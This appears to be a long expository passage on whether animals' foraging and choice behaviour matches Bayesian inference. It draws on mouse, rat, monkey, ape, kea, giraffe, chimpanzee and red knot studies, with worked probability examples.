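In the rat task, the two sides were equally likely at the start of each trial. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, gave mice a task in which one side was usually more likely, but the favoured side changed without any signal. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. The first 90 trials had equal odds. After that, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for between 20 and 100 trials, then on the other side 80% of the time, and so on. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed the behaviour of 139 mice on this task.

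The contrast of the pattern varied and was zero on about one trial in nine. On these trials the mouse saw no pattern, but it could still earn water by turning the wheel correctly. It had only its prior to guide its choices, so they show what it expected.

A Bayesian can learn the current odds quickly. A pattern on the right is four times as probable in a block that favours the right as in one that favours the left, so three in a row multiply the odds of a right-favouring block by 64. The mice also learned, choosing the more likely side more often. The effect was largest when the pattern was invisible and almost disappeared when the pattern was easy to see. A mouse that only had a habit of turning the wheel one way would have shown the same bias at every contrast.

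The mice were correct on 58.7% of the invisible trials. Findling and colleagues compared them with a simulated observer that calculated the exact probability for each side and chose sides in proportion to those probabilities, which scored 61.1%. This is a lenient standard, because an observer that always chose the more probable side would do better. The mice also recovered more slowly when the odds changed, with a time constant of about five trials, compared with about two and a half for the simulated observer.

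Findling and colleagues then fitted several rules to the mice's choices. For most mice in most sessions, the best rule was an average of the mouse's own recent choices, weighted toward the latest ones. This is a linear operator like those described earlier, but it tracks what the mouse did instead of what it saw or earned. The weight on a past choice fell by about two thirds every five or six trials. The Bayesian observer fit less well, as did a similar average of where the patterns had actually appeared and several rules based on repeating earlier choices.

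The mice made two kinds of mistake that a Bayesian would not. They developed expectations during the first 90 trials, when the odds were equal, and they learned the wrong thing from errors. Suppose the right side is currently favoured, the pattern is invisible and the mouse turns the wheel as if the pattern were on the left. The lack of water shows that the pattern was on the right, so a Bayesian would become more confident in the right. A mouse that averages its own choices would become more inclined to choose left. As this rule predicts, the mice did worse on invisible trials after an error than after a correct choice.

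Findling and colleagues calculated that the rule lowers accuracy by only 1.9% compared with the full Bayesian calculation, and that the mice averaged over nearly the best number of past choices. They write in the abstract that the mice estimate the prior probability, and in the discussion they describe the mice's use of it as nearly optimal. Both descriptions are fair if they refer to how well the mice do, but the mice's errors show that they did not use the full Bayesian calculation.

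The researchers also recorded from the mice's brains, and could read out the Bayesian estimate of the odds from activity in about 30% of the 242 regions they examined. The average of recent choices matched the activity even better. A simpler estimate can be closely correlated with the Bayesian one, so a signal that tracks the Bayesian estimate doesn't prove that the brain calculates it.

Mice in a changing environment also departed from the Bayesian prediction. In *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (2022), thirsty mice chose between two ports whose chances of giving water changed over time, and their choices sometimes seemed random.

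Animals can still get better with practice at handling unannounced changes. *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility* (Lukas, 2024) reanalysed experiments with 19 wild-caught grackles, a kind of American blackbird. The birds learned which of two cues led to food, and then the experimenters reversed the cues. Eight birds went through a series of reversals, and by the end they updated their estimates more than twice as fast as at the beginning and relied about a third less on what they had learned. Lukas and colleagues had predicted both changes by calculating what would bring the birds the most food.

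"Bayesian" in the title of the grackle paper describes the statistical method the researchers used to fit the model. The birds in the model follow a simple updating rule, but they adjust how quickly they update to suit a world in which cues often reverse, as a Bayesian would after learning how often things change.

### Monkeys that add up shapes

Yang and Shadlen (2007) gave monkeys more evidence to combine than the mice, which had one visible pattern and one expectation. According to *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, a monkey saw a red target and a green target, followed by four shapes, one after another. Each shape was evidence about which target would bring a reward. Some shapes strongly favoured red, some strongly favoured green, and others were weaker evidence. The monkey answered by looking at one of the targets.

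A Bayesian combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, or equivalently by adding the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose the experimenter gives each shape a weight equal to the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio in favour of red. Four shapes with weights of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 add up to 1.0, so if red starts at even odds, the odds become 10 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 91%. The monkeys' choices showed that they gave more weight to the shapes that carried stronger evidence.

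*Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* describes a harder version of the task with two monkeys. Each trial had six shapes, drawn from a set of six that could each be red or green. The shapes of each colour determined the chance of a large reward from the target of that colour. There are almost three million possible sequences, or more than 12,000 combinations if order is ignored, which is too many for a monkey to have learned the right response to each separately. Budaev and colleagues' objection about stored responses therefore does not apply. A monkey that chooses well across so many combinations must be combining the shapes in some way.

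The monkey may still be using a simple method, such as learning how strongly each shape is associated with reward and adding up the associations, much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does. A model with only one layer of adjustable connections had learned a simplified version of the task before the work described in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags*. The choices alone are also little evidence of whether the monkey's estimates are accurate. In the six-shape version, it only has to know which colour has the larger total. If it gave every shape twice its proper weight, it would be far too confident but make exactly the same choices.

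### Base rates and training history

When the pattern was faint, the International Brain Laboratory's mice had to weigh the evidence against the base rate, which is how likely each side was before any evidence appeared. Neither shape task, as described, tests this. Suppose a mouse is in a block that favours the right by 4 to 1, and it sees something three times as probable if the pattern is on the left than if it is on the right. The odds still favour the right by 4 to 3. The mice leaned towards the favoured side in such cases, so they were not neglecting the base rate.

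Training gave the mice a good reason to use the base rate, because nothing else could help them on trials where the stimulus was invisible. By contrast, Fantino, Kanevsky and Charlton taught pigeons to neglect base rates by training them on trials where the sample always indicated the correct choice. Whether a trained animal uses base rates therefore depends a good deal on what its training rewarded. Neither result shows how mice or pigeons treat base rates in the wild.

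### Waiting as a wager

The monkey whose estimates are twice as strong as they should be makes the right choices but is overconfident. To detect this, an experimenter needs to measure how sure the animal is as well as which side it prefers. One way is to make it wait for its reward. Kepecs and colleagues (2008) and Lak and colleagues (2014) did this with rats that smelled mixtures of two odours and chose a side according to which odour was stronger. The reward for a correct choice came only after a delay, and the rat could give up and start a new trial. A rat that is sure it chose correctly should wait longer.

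The waiting time is a wager because the rat gives up time it could have spent on another trial. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* makes this point about a different task, in which rats and people spent longer trying to collect a reward after choosing the option that was rewarded more often.

How long the rat should wait depends on the cost of waiting as well as on its confidence. Suppose the reward for a correct choice arrives at random, after 2 seconds on average, and never arrives after a wrong one. As the rat waits without reward, it becomes more likely that it was wrong. After t seconds, the odds that it was right are

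starting odds × e^(−t/2)

If the rat knew it was right, it could expect rewards at a rate of one every 2 seconds. The chance that it was wrong lowers this expected rate, and the rat should leave when the rate falls to what it could get by starting a new trial. If new trials bring one reward every 10 seconds on average, it should leave when the probability that it was right drops to 20%. If they bring one every 5 seconds, it gives up twice as much reward for each second it waits, and it should leave at 40%.

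| Initial confidence | Longest wait if new trials pay once every 10 s | Longest wait if new trials pay once every 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 90% | 7.2 s | 5.2 s |

A rat could therefore wait 5.2 seconds because it is 90% sure and could get a lot of reward elsewhere, or because it is only 77% sure and could get less. A thirsty rat and a sated one may wait for different lengths of time even if they are equally confident. As with the hare, many combinations of belief and goal could produce the same observed threshold.

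The difference between two waits is more useful. In the table, the rat waits 3.6 seconds longer when it is 90% sure than when it is 60% sure, whatever it could earn elsewhere. An experimenter who mixes easy and difficult odours in a single session can compare the rat's confidence in each without knowing how much the rat gives up by waiting. But this works only if the rat gives up the same amount after both kinds of odour and has learned how the delays vary. If it expected delays of 4 seconds on average instead of 2, the same difference in confidence would make it wait 7.2 seconds longer.

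Brain experiments can have the same ambiguity. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* reports that stimulating the serotonin supply to parts of the brain made animals wait longer for a reward. The paper's Bayesian model treats serotonin as a signal of the prior probability that the reward will come, but an animal that minded waiting less would also wait longer. The stimulation had different effects when the delay was more uncertain, so there is more to explain than a general increase in patience. To fit these results, however, the researchers had to assume that two brain areas represent different expectations about the delay.

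Experimenters can instead offer a certain reward that is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment by Kiani and colleagues in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the monkeys could choose a third target for a sure reward. Foote and Crystal gave a similar option to rats that had to classify sounds as short or long. Some of the rats often took the sure reward when a sound's duration was close to the boundary between the two, where they were most likely to be wrong.

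*Optimal temporal risk assessment* points out a simpler explanation for the rats' behaviour. They could have learned that classifying medium durations brought little reward, as they might with any other cue, without any sense of how reliable their own timing was. The same objection applies to waiting times, since a rat could learn that a certain smell often goes unrewarded. Öztel and Balcı (2024), in *Mice monitor their timing errors*, say earlier tests of whether animals know about their own timing errors had this kind of weakness, and they designed a task to avoid it. For the as-if question, the objection matters no more than it did for the squirrel and its nuts, though a rat that had learned only how often each smell is rewarded might do much worse with an unfamiliar one.

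### Tens of thousands of trials

Animals in these experiments get far more practice than a forager could expect with any one set of odds. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, rats averaged 108,126 trials each on a task like the one with changing clicks, over 118 to 308 sessions. The bumblebees that learned about variable patches needed only a few hours and as few as 45 patches.

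With so much practice, a rat has time to find a good policy by trial and error. One of the rats that Piet and colleagues moved to unchanging speakers began to adjust within its first 7,500 trials, but it reached the new best rate of discounting only in its fourth block of 7,500, which would take more than three weeks to reach at the study's highest rate of 1,000 trials a day. A rat in the wild would rarely meet the same conditions so many times before they changed. The result shows that a rat can come to match the Bayesian prediction, but it is little evidence of whether rats do so with less practice.

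The mice that switched feeders also needed training to learn the task, but when the odds changed, they responded too quickly to have found the new target by trial and error. Training may teach an animal which quantity to track, so that it can then use new values of that quantity almost at once. The rat in the click task had a harder problem, because it had to learn how often the speakers swapped without ever observing a swap directly.

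Practice doesn't remove all errors. Le (2023) studied mice in a task in which one option was always right until the experimenters reversed the two. Even expert mice changed their choices noisily and earned less reward than they could have. Averages can also hide what an individual is doing. According to World Wide's *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, mice switch between engaged and disengaged behaviour within a session, and each state lasts for tens to hundreds of trials. A mouse that always uses the odds when engaged and guesses when disengaged will look, on average, like one that always uses the odds but gives them too little weight.

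Some of these errors could be sensible. In Popular Science's *Lab mice might be doing their own experiments*, the neuroscientist Kishore Kuchibhotla suggests that mice keep exploring because they don't know when the rules may change. A mouse whose ancestors lived in a changeable world might keep checking an option however long ago it stopped giving rewards. The mouse can't know that the odds will stay fixed, so comparing it with a Bayesian that does know would make it look less competent than it is.

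Researchers can get some idea of whether training has a wider effect by giving the animals a different problem afterwards. The grackles trained on repeated reversals later tried to open a puzzle box with several solutions. Birds with more extreme rates of updating, or more extreme sensitivity to what they had learned, found more solutions. The differences between these birds therefore extended beyond the original task. But the box had no known odds, so success with it cannot show that the birds were better at estimating probabilities.

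## Inference from visible samples and revision of beliefs

An experimenter can avoid months of training by showing an animal the odds. In a hidden-draw test, the animal sees two transparent jars, each holding a mixture of a food it likes and one it likes less. The experimenter takes an item from each jar without showing the animal, holds out both closed fists, and gives the animal whatever is in the fist it touches. An ape can finish an experiment in 12 trials.

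This test measures only one of three abilities that are easy to confuse. Predicting a sample means using the visible contents of a jar to work out what a single draw is likely to be. Inferring a population means using a few draws to work out a jar's hidden contents. Revising a belief means changing an earlier conclusion when new evidence arrives.

An animal that predicts a sample can already see what the jar holds, so it needs only the likelihood, P(A | S), and has no prior to update. For this reason, Valone does not count success in hidden-draw tests as evidence of Bayesian-like estimation. The other two abilities bear on Bayesian updating more directly because both require the animal to reach a posterior.

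### Ruling out shortcuts

Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues (2014), in *Apes are intuitive statisticians*, offered apes a choice between a bucket with 12 banana pellets and 3 pieces of carrot and another with 100 pellets and 400 pieces of carrot. The apes preferred banana to carrot. A random draw from the first bucket has an 80% chance of being banana, compared with 20% for the second. An ape that chose the bucket with more banana pellets would therefore choose wrongly, but it could choose correctly without considering proportions by avoiding the bucket with more carrot.

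An animal choosing between two jars might pick the one with more good items, or the one with fewer bad items, without comparing proportions. No single pair of jars can rule out both shortcuts, because the jar with the higher proportion of good items would need to have fewer good items and more bad ones than the other, which is impossible. Experimenters therefore need several comparisons.

| Better jar (good : bad) | Other jar | Jar with more good items | Jar with fewer bad items | Animals given a comparison of this kind |
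|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 : 16 | 16 : 64 | Better | Better | All those described below |
| 12 : 3 | 100 : 400 | Other | Better | Apes, capuchins, macaques |
| 20 : 4 | 20 : 100 | Tie | Better | Macaques, kea, giraffes |
| 57 : 63 | 3 : 63 | Better | Tie | Capuchins, macaques, kea, giraffes |

Experimenters also control for simpler strategies. They cross their arms on some trials so that an animal can't succeed by choosing the fist nearest the better jar, and they use opaque containers to check whether it can choose correctly by smell.

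### Apes and monkeys

Rakoczy and colleagues tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo, with 20 to 31 apes in each experiment. The apes chose correctly on 71% of trials when the buckets held 64:16 and 16:64, and on 63% when they held 12:3 and 100:400. In the second case, the experimenter could not know what was in her hands, so she could not have given the answer away.

The apes had little chance to learn by trial and error. In the 12:3 comparison, 20 of the 26 apes were right on their first trial, a higher rate than over the whole experiment. But the better bucket also had fewer carrots in every comparison that Rakoczy and colleagues used, so avoiding carrots would have worked too.

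Tecwyn, Denison and colleagues (2016), in *Intuitive probabilistic inference in capuchin monkeys*, designed a comparison to rule out the possibility that the monkeys were simply avoiding pellets. Both jars held 200 monkey pellets, so avoiding pellets could not help, but one held 100 peanuts and the other held 22. The 19 capuchins had done better than chance in the earlier comparisons, including one in which the jar with the higher proportion of peanuts held fewer of them. In this comparison they leaned towards the jar with the higher proportion, but the result was only marginal (p < 0.07).

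This comparison was also harder. Choosing the better jar raised the chance of a peanut by 23 percentage points, from 10% to 33%, compared with 60 points when the jars held 80% and 20% peanuts. In the earlier mixed comparisons, the experimenter had also always handed over the more common item, so monkeys that chose the better jar always got a peanut. The monkeys may have been avoiding pellets, or they may have had too little reason to choose carefully. They made mistakes even when one jar held only peanuts and the other only pellets, which suggests that the procedure itself was difficult for them.

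Long-tailed macaques did worse. Placì, Eckert and colleagues tested 11 of them with grapes and monkey chow in *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* (2018). The macaques chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the bucket with the higher proportion of grapes also held more grapes. When the buckets held grapes and chow in ratios of 12:3 and 100:400, they chose correctly on 55%, which was not reliably different from chance. Some hardly looked at the buckets. One macaque, Max, chose the same side on all 12 trials in several conditions, which guaranteed him a score of six.

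Beaud, Detourbet and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?*, used all four kinds of comparison and added jars with equal proportions but different totals. Ten monkeys completed 20 trials in each condition. As a group, they chose correctly on 84% of trials when the proportions were reversed, 79% when the jars held equal numbers of beans (the less-liked food), and 64% when they held equal numbers of peanuts. In the two conditions where the better jar held fewer peanuts, they scored 43% and 54%, no different from chance.

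The group averages hide very different monkeys.

| Peanuts : beans in jar A | Jar B | Ficelle chose A | Eric chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 : 60 | 60 : 240 | 85% | 100% |
| 32 : 8 | 256 : 1,024 | 75% | 10% |
| 56 : 14 | 168 : 672 | 70% | 10% |
| 128 : 32 | 128 : 512 | 85% | 75% |
| 128 : 160 | 8 : 160 | 75% | 95% |
| 20 : 20 | 640 : 640 | 55% | 5% |
| 80 : 80 | 320 : 320 | 40% | 25% |

Ficelle chose the better jar whenever the proportions differed and had no clear preference when they were equal. Beaud and colleagues conclude that she relied on proportions. They think Eric may have used proportions in some contexts and the number of peanuts in others, but all seven of his results also fit a simple rule of choosing the jar with more peanuts or, if the jars have the same number of peanuts, the one with fewer beans. Another monkey, Abricot, showed the same pattern. Most of the others also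 relied mainly on the number of peanuts, while two tended to repeat a choice that had just brought a peanut and to switch after a bean.

### Kea and giraffes

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot, with black tokens that the birds could exchange for food and orange ones that they could not. They started with a simple reversal, 100:20 against 20:100, then used the 20:4 and 57:63 comparisons from the first table. In the first 20 trials of each condition, three kea beat chance on the reversal, four when the number of black tokens was equal, and all six when the number of orange tokens was equal. Between conditions, each bird kept practising until it was right on 17 trials out of 20.

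Bastos and Taylor later found that the kea might have glimpsed a token between the experimenter's fingers. Their *Addendum* (2020) reports 10 such trials among the 432 they could check on video. Removing or replacing these trials, and a similar share of those they could not check, made little difference to the results. They also offered the kea two jars with equal proportions while one hand always held a black token. None of the birds did better than chance, so the kea were probably not using cues from the experimenter.

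Caicoya, Colell and Amici (2023), in *Giraffes make decisions based on statistical information*, gave nearly the same comparisons to four giraffes at Barcelona Zoo, using carrots and zucchini. All four reached 17 correct choices out of 20 in every comparison within two sessions. When the experimenter secretly took zucchini from the carrot-rich container, the giraffes still mostly chose the hand that had reached into it, so they can't have been relying on smell or on hints about what the hand held.

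Both studies conclude that the animals used proportions rather than simpler rules about quantity. Their controls rule out the possibility that the animals looked only at good items or only at bad items, but an animal using Eric's rule would have passed all three comparisons. Neither the kea nor the giraffes had to choose between a better proportion and a larger number of good items, the choice on which Eric failed.

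Even Ficelle might have used a shortcut, such as subtracting the number of beans from the number of peanuts and choosing the jar with the higher result. A monkey using this rule would prefer 32:8, which gives 24, to 256:1,024, which gives −768, and would have no preference between 20:20 and 640:640. The rule gives the right answer in every comparison described so far, including those given to the apes. An experimenter could test for this rule with jars of 12:3 and 60:30. The first has the higher proportion of peanuts, 80% against 67%, but the second has the larger difference, 30 against 9.

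Bastos and Taylor also put a barrier halfway down each jar, so that the experimenter could draw only from the top. Both jars held 40 black and 40 orange tokens in total, but the ratio above the barrier was 20:4 in one and 20:20 in the other. Five of the six kea beat chance both in this version and in one where the ratios above the barrier were 20:20 and 4:20. The kea had learned about barriers beforehand. Without such training, only one of the four giraffes solved a similar task. Chimpanzees also failed to take spatial information into account in *The ape lottery* (Eckert, Rakoczy and colleagues, 2021). The barrier results show that some kea attended to what the experimenter could reach, although Eric's rule would again have worked if the birds applied it only to the top half.

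### What a failure means

An animal that barely prefers one food to the other gains little by choosing the better jar. Researchers usually check that it prefers the intended food, but not how strongly. A monkey might take a peanut over a bean 12 times out of 12 and still value the bean at 80% of a peanut. Choosing an 80% jar over a 20% jar would then gain the monkey the equivalent of only 12 peanuts in 100 trials. In the capuchins' hardest comparison, it would gain fewer than five. The kea had a stronger incentive, because an orange token was worthless to them.

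A weak preference for peanuts can explain scores near 50%, but not Eric's. He chose the jar with more peanuts on 90% of trials when that was the wrong jar, so he clearly cared about peanuts. His preference may even have been so strong that he found the sight of so many hard to resist. Choosing the jar with more peanuts may also reflect a rule that serves him well elsewhere, because a monkey that can eat from a food source for as long as it likes should often choose the source with the most good food. Beaud and colleagues suggest that number and proportion may seldom conflict in the wild.

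Small samples limit what success or failure can show. If only half of all giraffes could pass, four picked at random would still all pass about 6% of the time. With 12 trials per condition, as in the long-tailed macaque study, an animal that chose correctly 70% of the time would score 11 or 12 only about 8.5% of the time, so most animals with that ability would appear to be guessing. Of the 23 Tonkean macaques that started, only 13 passed the training and completed a test session, so they were also a selected group.

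These studies are better at showing that some individuals can do the task than at showing how common the ability is. Six kea are enough to show that some can do it. A bird that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, so three or more of the six would be very unlikely to do so by luck.

### From a sample to a population

A forager usually faces the reverse problem. It finds a few items and has to judge what the rest of the patch is like. Suppose a hidden jar is either 80% or 20% peanuts, and five random draws from a large jar produce four peanuts and one bean. The likelihood ratio is

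(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64

If the two kinds of jar are equally common, the odds are 64 to 1 that this one is rich. If only one jar in 100 is rich, the odds are 64 to 99, so the jar is more likely to be poor. An animal predicting a draw from a jar whose contents it can see does not have to weigh a prior in this way.

Apes have had limited success with this inference. Researchers showed them samples from two populations and let them choose one. The apes picked the population whose sample had the higher proportion of preferred items, as long as that sample also held more of those items. When one sample had the higher proportion but the other held more preferred items, the apes chose at random. Bumblebees, by contrast, used the rewards they had found to judge how many were left in a patch. The bees had visited dozens of patches themselves, whereas the apes had to learn from what an experimenter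 showed them.

The kea faced a similar problem when they had to judge people instead of jars. One experimenter looked into a jar with 10 black and 100 orange tokens and always picked a black one. Another also picked only black tokens, but without looking and from a jar of mostly black tokens. A person choosing blindly from the first jar would get a black token only 9% of the time, so repeated success is strong evidence of deliberate choice. When both experimenters then drew from jars with equal numbers of black and orange tokens, three of the six kea preferred the one who had been choosing deliberately.

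### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda would give up a belief when given evidence against it. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue in favour of one. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a clue in favour of the other, and chose again. In the first experiment, the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane, and the weak clue was the sound of something moving when the experimenter shook the box. In the second, that sound was the strong clue, and the weak clue was a trail of food leading to the box.

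Chimpanzees usually kept their first choice if the strong clue came first and switched if the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, reports a sample of 15 chimpanzees and a clear difference between the two orders in both experiments.

A Bayesian should behave this way. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box at the start, and seeing the food has a likelihood ratio of 20, the sound 4 and the trail 2. If the chimpanzee hears a sound from box B and then sees food in box A, the odds move from 4 to 1 in favour of B to 5 to 1 in favour of A. If it receives the clues in the opposite order, the odds move from 20 to 1 in favour of A to the same 5 to 1.

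According to Nautilus, the researchers concluded that chimpanzees weigh the relative strength of each type of evidence and so don't give it a fixed value. But fixed values explain the results equally well. For example, if a sight is worth 20, a sound 4 and a trail 2, the sound is weaker than the sight and stronger than the trail.

The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* describe five models that Schleihauf and colleagues compared.

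| Model | What determines the second choice | Strong clue first | Weak clue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | Sum of both clues | Stay | Switch |
| Belief perseveration | First clue only | Stay | Stay |
| Recency bias | Second clue only | Switch | Switch |
| Cue saliency | Stronger clue only | Stay | Switch |
| Null | Neither clue | Random | Random |

The rational-choice model adds the strengths of the clues, much as a Bayesian adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Schleihauf and colleagues found that the chimpanzees behaved as this model predicts. They needed more experiments because a chimpanzee that noticed only the more striking clue would stay and switch in the same situations, as the table shows.

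Researchers gave chimpanzees three boxes, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none, and then removed the box with the strong clue. A chimpanzee that had taken in only the strong clue should have guessed between the remaining two. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had remembered that clue as well.

The next experiment tested whether chimpanzees counted the same evidence twice. They first heard a sound suggesting that one box held food and saw food in the other. After they had chosen, the experimenter either shook the first box again or dropped another piece of food into it. Shaking it again adds little evidence, because the same object makes the same noise. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* reports that the chimpanzees were more likely to switch after hearing the second piece drop. However, a second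 piece of food could also make the box more valuable. If a chimpanzee thought the odds were 2 to 1 against that box but expected it to hold twice as much food, the two boxes would be equally attractive. It could then switch without thinking that the box was more likely to contain food.

### When evidence stops counting

In the last experiment, Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees information that undermined evidence they had already used, which philosophers call an undermining defeater. In one version, a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took a stone out of it. In another, the chimpanzee had seen what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed a pane with a picture of an apple stuck to it. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes revealed a leaf, which could not have made the noise, or a clear pane. The 22 chimpanzees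 switched boxes more often when the new information undermined their original evidence.

Suppose a trail of food leads to box B, with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of B, and a rattle comes from box A, with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of A. The odds favour A by 2 to 1. If the stone fully explains the rattle, the rattle's likelihood ratio drops to 1, and the odds favour B by 2 to 1.

This is difficult for an animal that keeps only a running total. It might know that box A is ahead, but not how much of that lead came from the rattle. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that the experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two experiments do not, because the chimpanzees kept track of the original information.

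A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzee thinks each box holds only one object, so a stone in box A means the food must be in B, and it can ignore the rattle. It might also just dislike boxes with stones. To check for such reactions, Schleihauf and colleagues ran trials in which chimpanzees saw the stone or the picture without any earlier clue. They conclude from the experiments as a whole that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. The claim that chimpanzees behave as if they update beliefs does not depend on whether they reflect or weigh evidence explicitly.

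Other animals did worse when they had to work out for themselves that a source was unreliable. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated where a reward was, and another was right only half the time. With two possible locations, the second person's signals have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should be given no weight. But when both people used a new signal, neither the children nor the animals trusted the reliable person more, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. The chimpanzees had an easier task because the experimenter showed them exactly what was wrong with the evidence.

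### Measuring the size of the revision

A chimpanzee's choice shows which box it thinks the evidence favours, but not how strongly. Schleihauf and colleagues estimated the strength of each clue from the choices themselves, so their model does not show whether the chimpanzees gave the clues the right weight.

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose a cup, then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted more often if they had not seen where the food went. Making the same offer after two conflicting clues could help test whether chimpanzees combine evidence as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian chimpanzee should be less sure of its choice than one that notices only the stronger clue, so it should accept the certain reward more readily.

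The rational-choice model also has no term for a prior. To test whether chimpanzees use one, an experimenter could hide the food in the left box on 90% of trials, then give a single clue that it is in the right box, either a sound or a view of the food. A Bayesian chimpanzee should stay with the left box after the sound, which is too weak to outweigh the base rate, but switch to the right box after seeing the food. A chimpanzee that considers only the latest evidence should choose the right box in both cases.

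## Finding out what a forager is maximising

A monkey's choice between two jars depends partly on how much more it likes peanuts than beans, which researchers rarely measure. Most foraging studies also leave the animal's goal unmeasured. They assume that it maximises energy gained per hour, then treat any departure from that as a sign of what it believes. A few researchers have instead tried to measure what the animal maximises, and some animals that seemed to be making mistakes turned out to be doing well at something other than gaining energy quickly.

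### Red knots and six leaving rules

The red knot is a shorebird that probes wet sand for buried shellfish and swallows them whole. In 2003, Jan van Gils and colleagues let four knots search patches of hidden prey in 24 trials, with 480 patch visits in all. They wanted to know how the birds judged a patch and what the birds were maximising when they left it.

Van Gils and colleagues first asked how the knots judged a patch. They compared six rules for when to leave, which differed in what a bird knew about patches in general and in how it used what it found in the current one. For each rule, they estimated the rate of finding prey that a bird using it would have expected when it left. If the knots used that rule, the estimate should be the same whether a patch started with a lot of food or a little.

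In Olsson's example, the forager searches patches that start with 10 or 20 items and leaves when it expects about seven more. Suppose it leaves a patch after finding seven items. An observer who applies the right rule will calculate that about seven items remain, whether the patch was poor or rich. An observer who assumes that the forager knew what was in each patch will calculate three remaining items for a poor patch and 13 for a rich one. Because this estimate varies with the starting food, the observer should reject that assumption.

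Only one of the six rules gave the knots a constant departure rate. A bird using this Bayesian rule estimates the patch's potential value, which is the rate at which it expects to find prey now plus the benefit of information that Olsson and Brown describe.

Van Gils and colleagues did not need to know the currency for their test. Whatever a knot is maximising, it should need the same return from every patch in the same environment, so they could look for a constant rate without knowing what it should be. The observer of the hare in the clearing had only one threshold to measure, which depended on the hare's prior multiplied by its stakes. A knot can leave after one find or ten, and its prior affects the best leaving time differently in each case. A wrong prior would therefore usually make the departure rate vary with the amount of food, whereas a change of currency would raise or lower the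 rate everywhere.

Four birds are a small sample, even if they visit many patches, and a seventh rule might have done as well as the best of the six. The evidence for a constant rate is only that van Gils and colleagues found no trend, although the same data were good enough to show one under the other five rules.

### What the threshold says about the currency

Once they had the leaving rule, van Gils and colleagues used its threshold to test what the birds were maximising. They calculated that a knot with a limited capacity to digest food would gain the most net energy over the day by leaving a patch when the patch's potential value fell to 0.17 prey per second. The birds left at 0.167 prey per second (95% confidence interval 0.151 to 0.184), or about one item every six seconds.

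The digestive limit matters because a knot has to crush its prey, shells included, in its gizzard. It can often find food faster than it can process it, so it has to stop and digest. Searching more efficiently then lets the bird get the same food with less effort, but doesn't let it eat more in a day.

Suppose a bird can digest energy at an average rate of Q over the day. While foraging it takes in energy at a higher rate, i, and spends it at rate f. While resting it spends energy at rate r. It needs to forage for only a fraction Q/i of the day, so its net gain per unit of time is

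Q − r − Q × (f − r) / i

The bird can change only the last term, so it does best by making i/(f − r) as large as possible. This means getting as much food as it can for each unit of energy that foraging uses beyond what resting would use. Biologists call i/(f − r) the foraging gain ratio.

A bird that maximises this ratio may leave patches at a different point from one that maximises its intake rate while foraging. In the patches that start with 10 grams of seed and lie one minute apart, a forager with no digestive limit should leave 3.2 grams behind if foraging uses little energy compared with what the food provides. Suppose instead that digestion limits the forager, and that a minute of travel uses four times as much energy above resting as a minute of search. The forager should then treat the one-minute journey as if it took four minutes, because the energy spent on the journey matters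 rather than the time. It should stay for 1.94 minutes and leave only 1.4 grams.

An observer who ignored digestion would see this animal leave behind less than half the predicted amount of food. The observer might conclude that it underestimated the other patches, when it had judged them correctly and was saving energy. If searching were more tiring than travelling, the animal would instead seem to leave too early.

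The agreement between 0.17 and 0.167 is impressive because the theory predicted a number, not just the direction of a difference. But the calculation relies on the Bayesian leaving rule, so the agreement supports the rule and the currency together. A different rule would give a different estimate of the birds' threshold, which might match another currency.

Sernland and colleagues explain why the two steps can be separated. A Bayesian forager that maximises its survival follows a leaving policy similar to that of one that maximises its intake, but it aims for a different rate, the one at which it is most likely to survive. Researchers can therefore learn about the animal's beliefs from the form of its policy and about its goal from the rate it requires.

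### Brown's equation

Wild animals also have to worry about predators and about the other things they could be doing. Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, put these on one scale. A forager that is behaving optimally should leave a patch when

H = C + P + MOC

H is the animal's harvest rate at that moment. C is the energy it spends on foraging, P is the cost of predation risk, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the animal could do with the time. All four terms are in the same units, such as joules per second. To express predation risk in joules, the ecologist asks how much extra energy the animal would need to make the risk worth taking.

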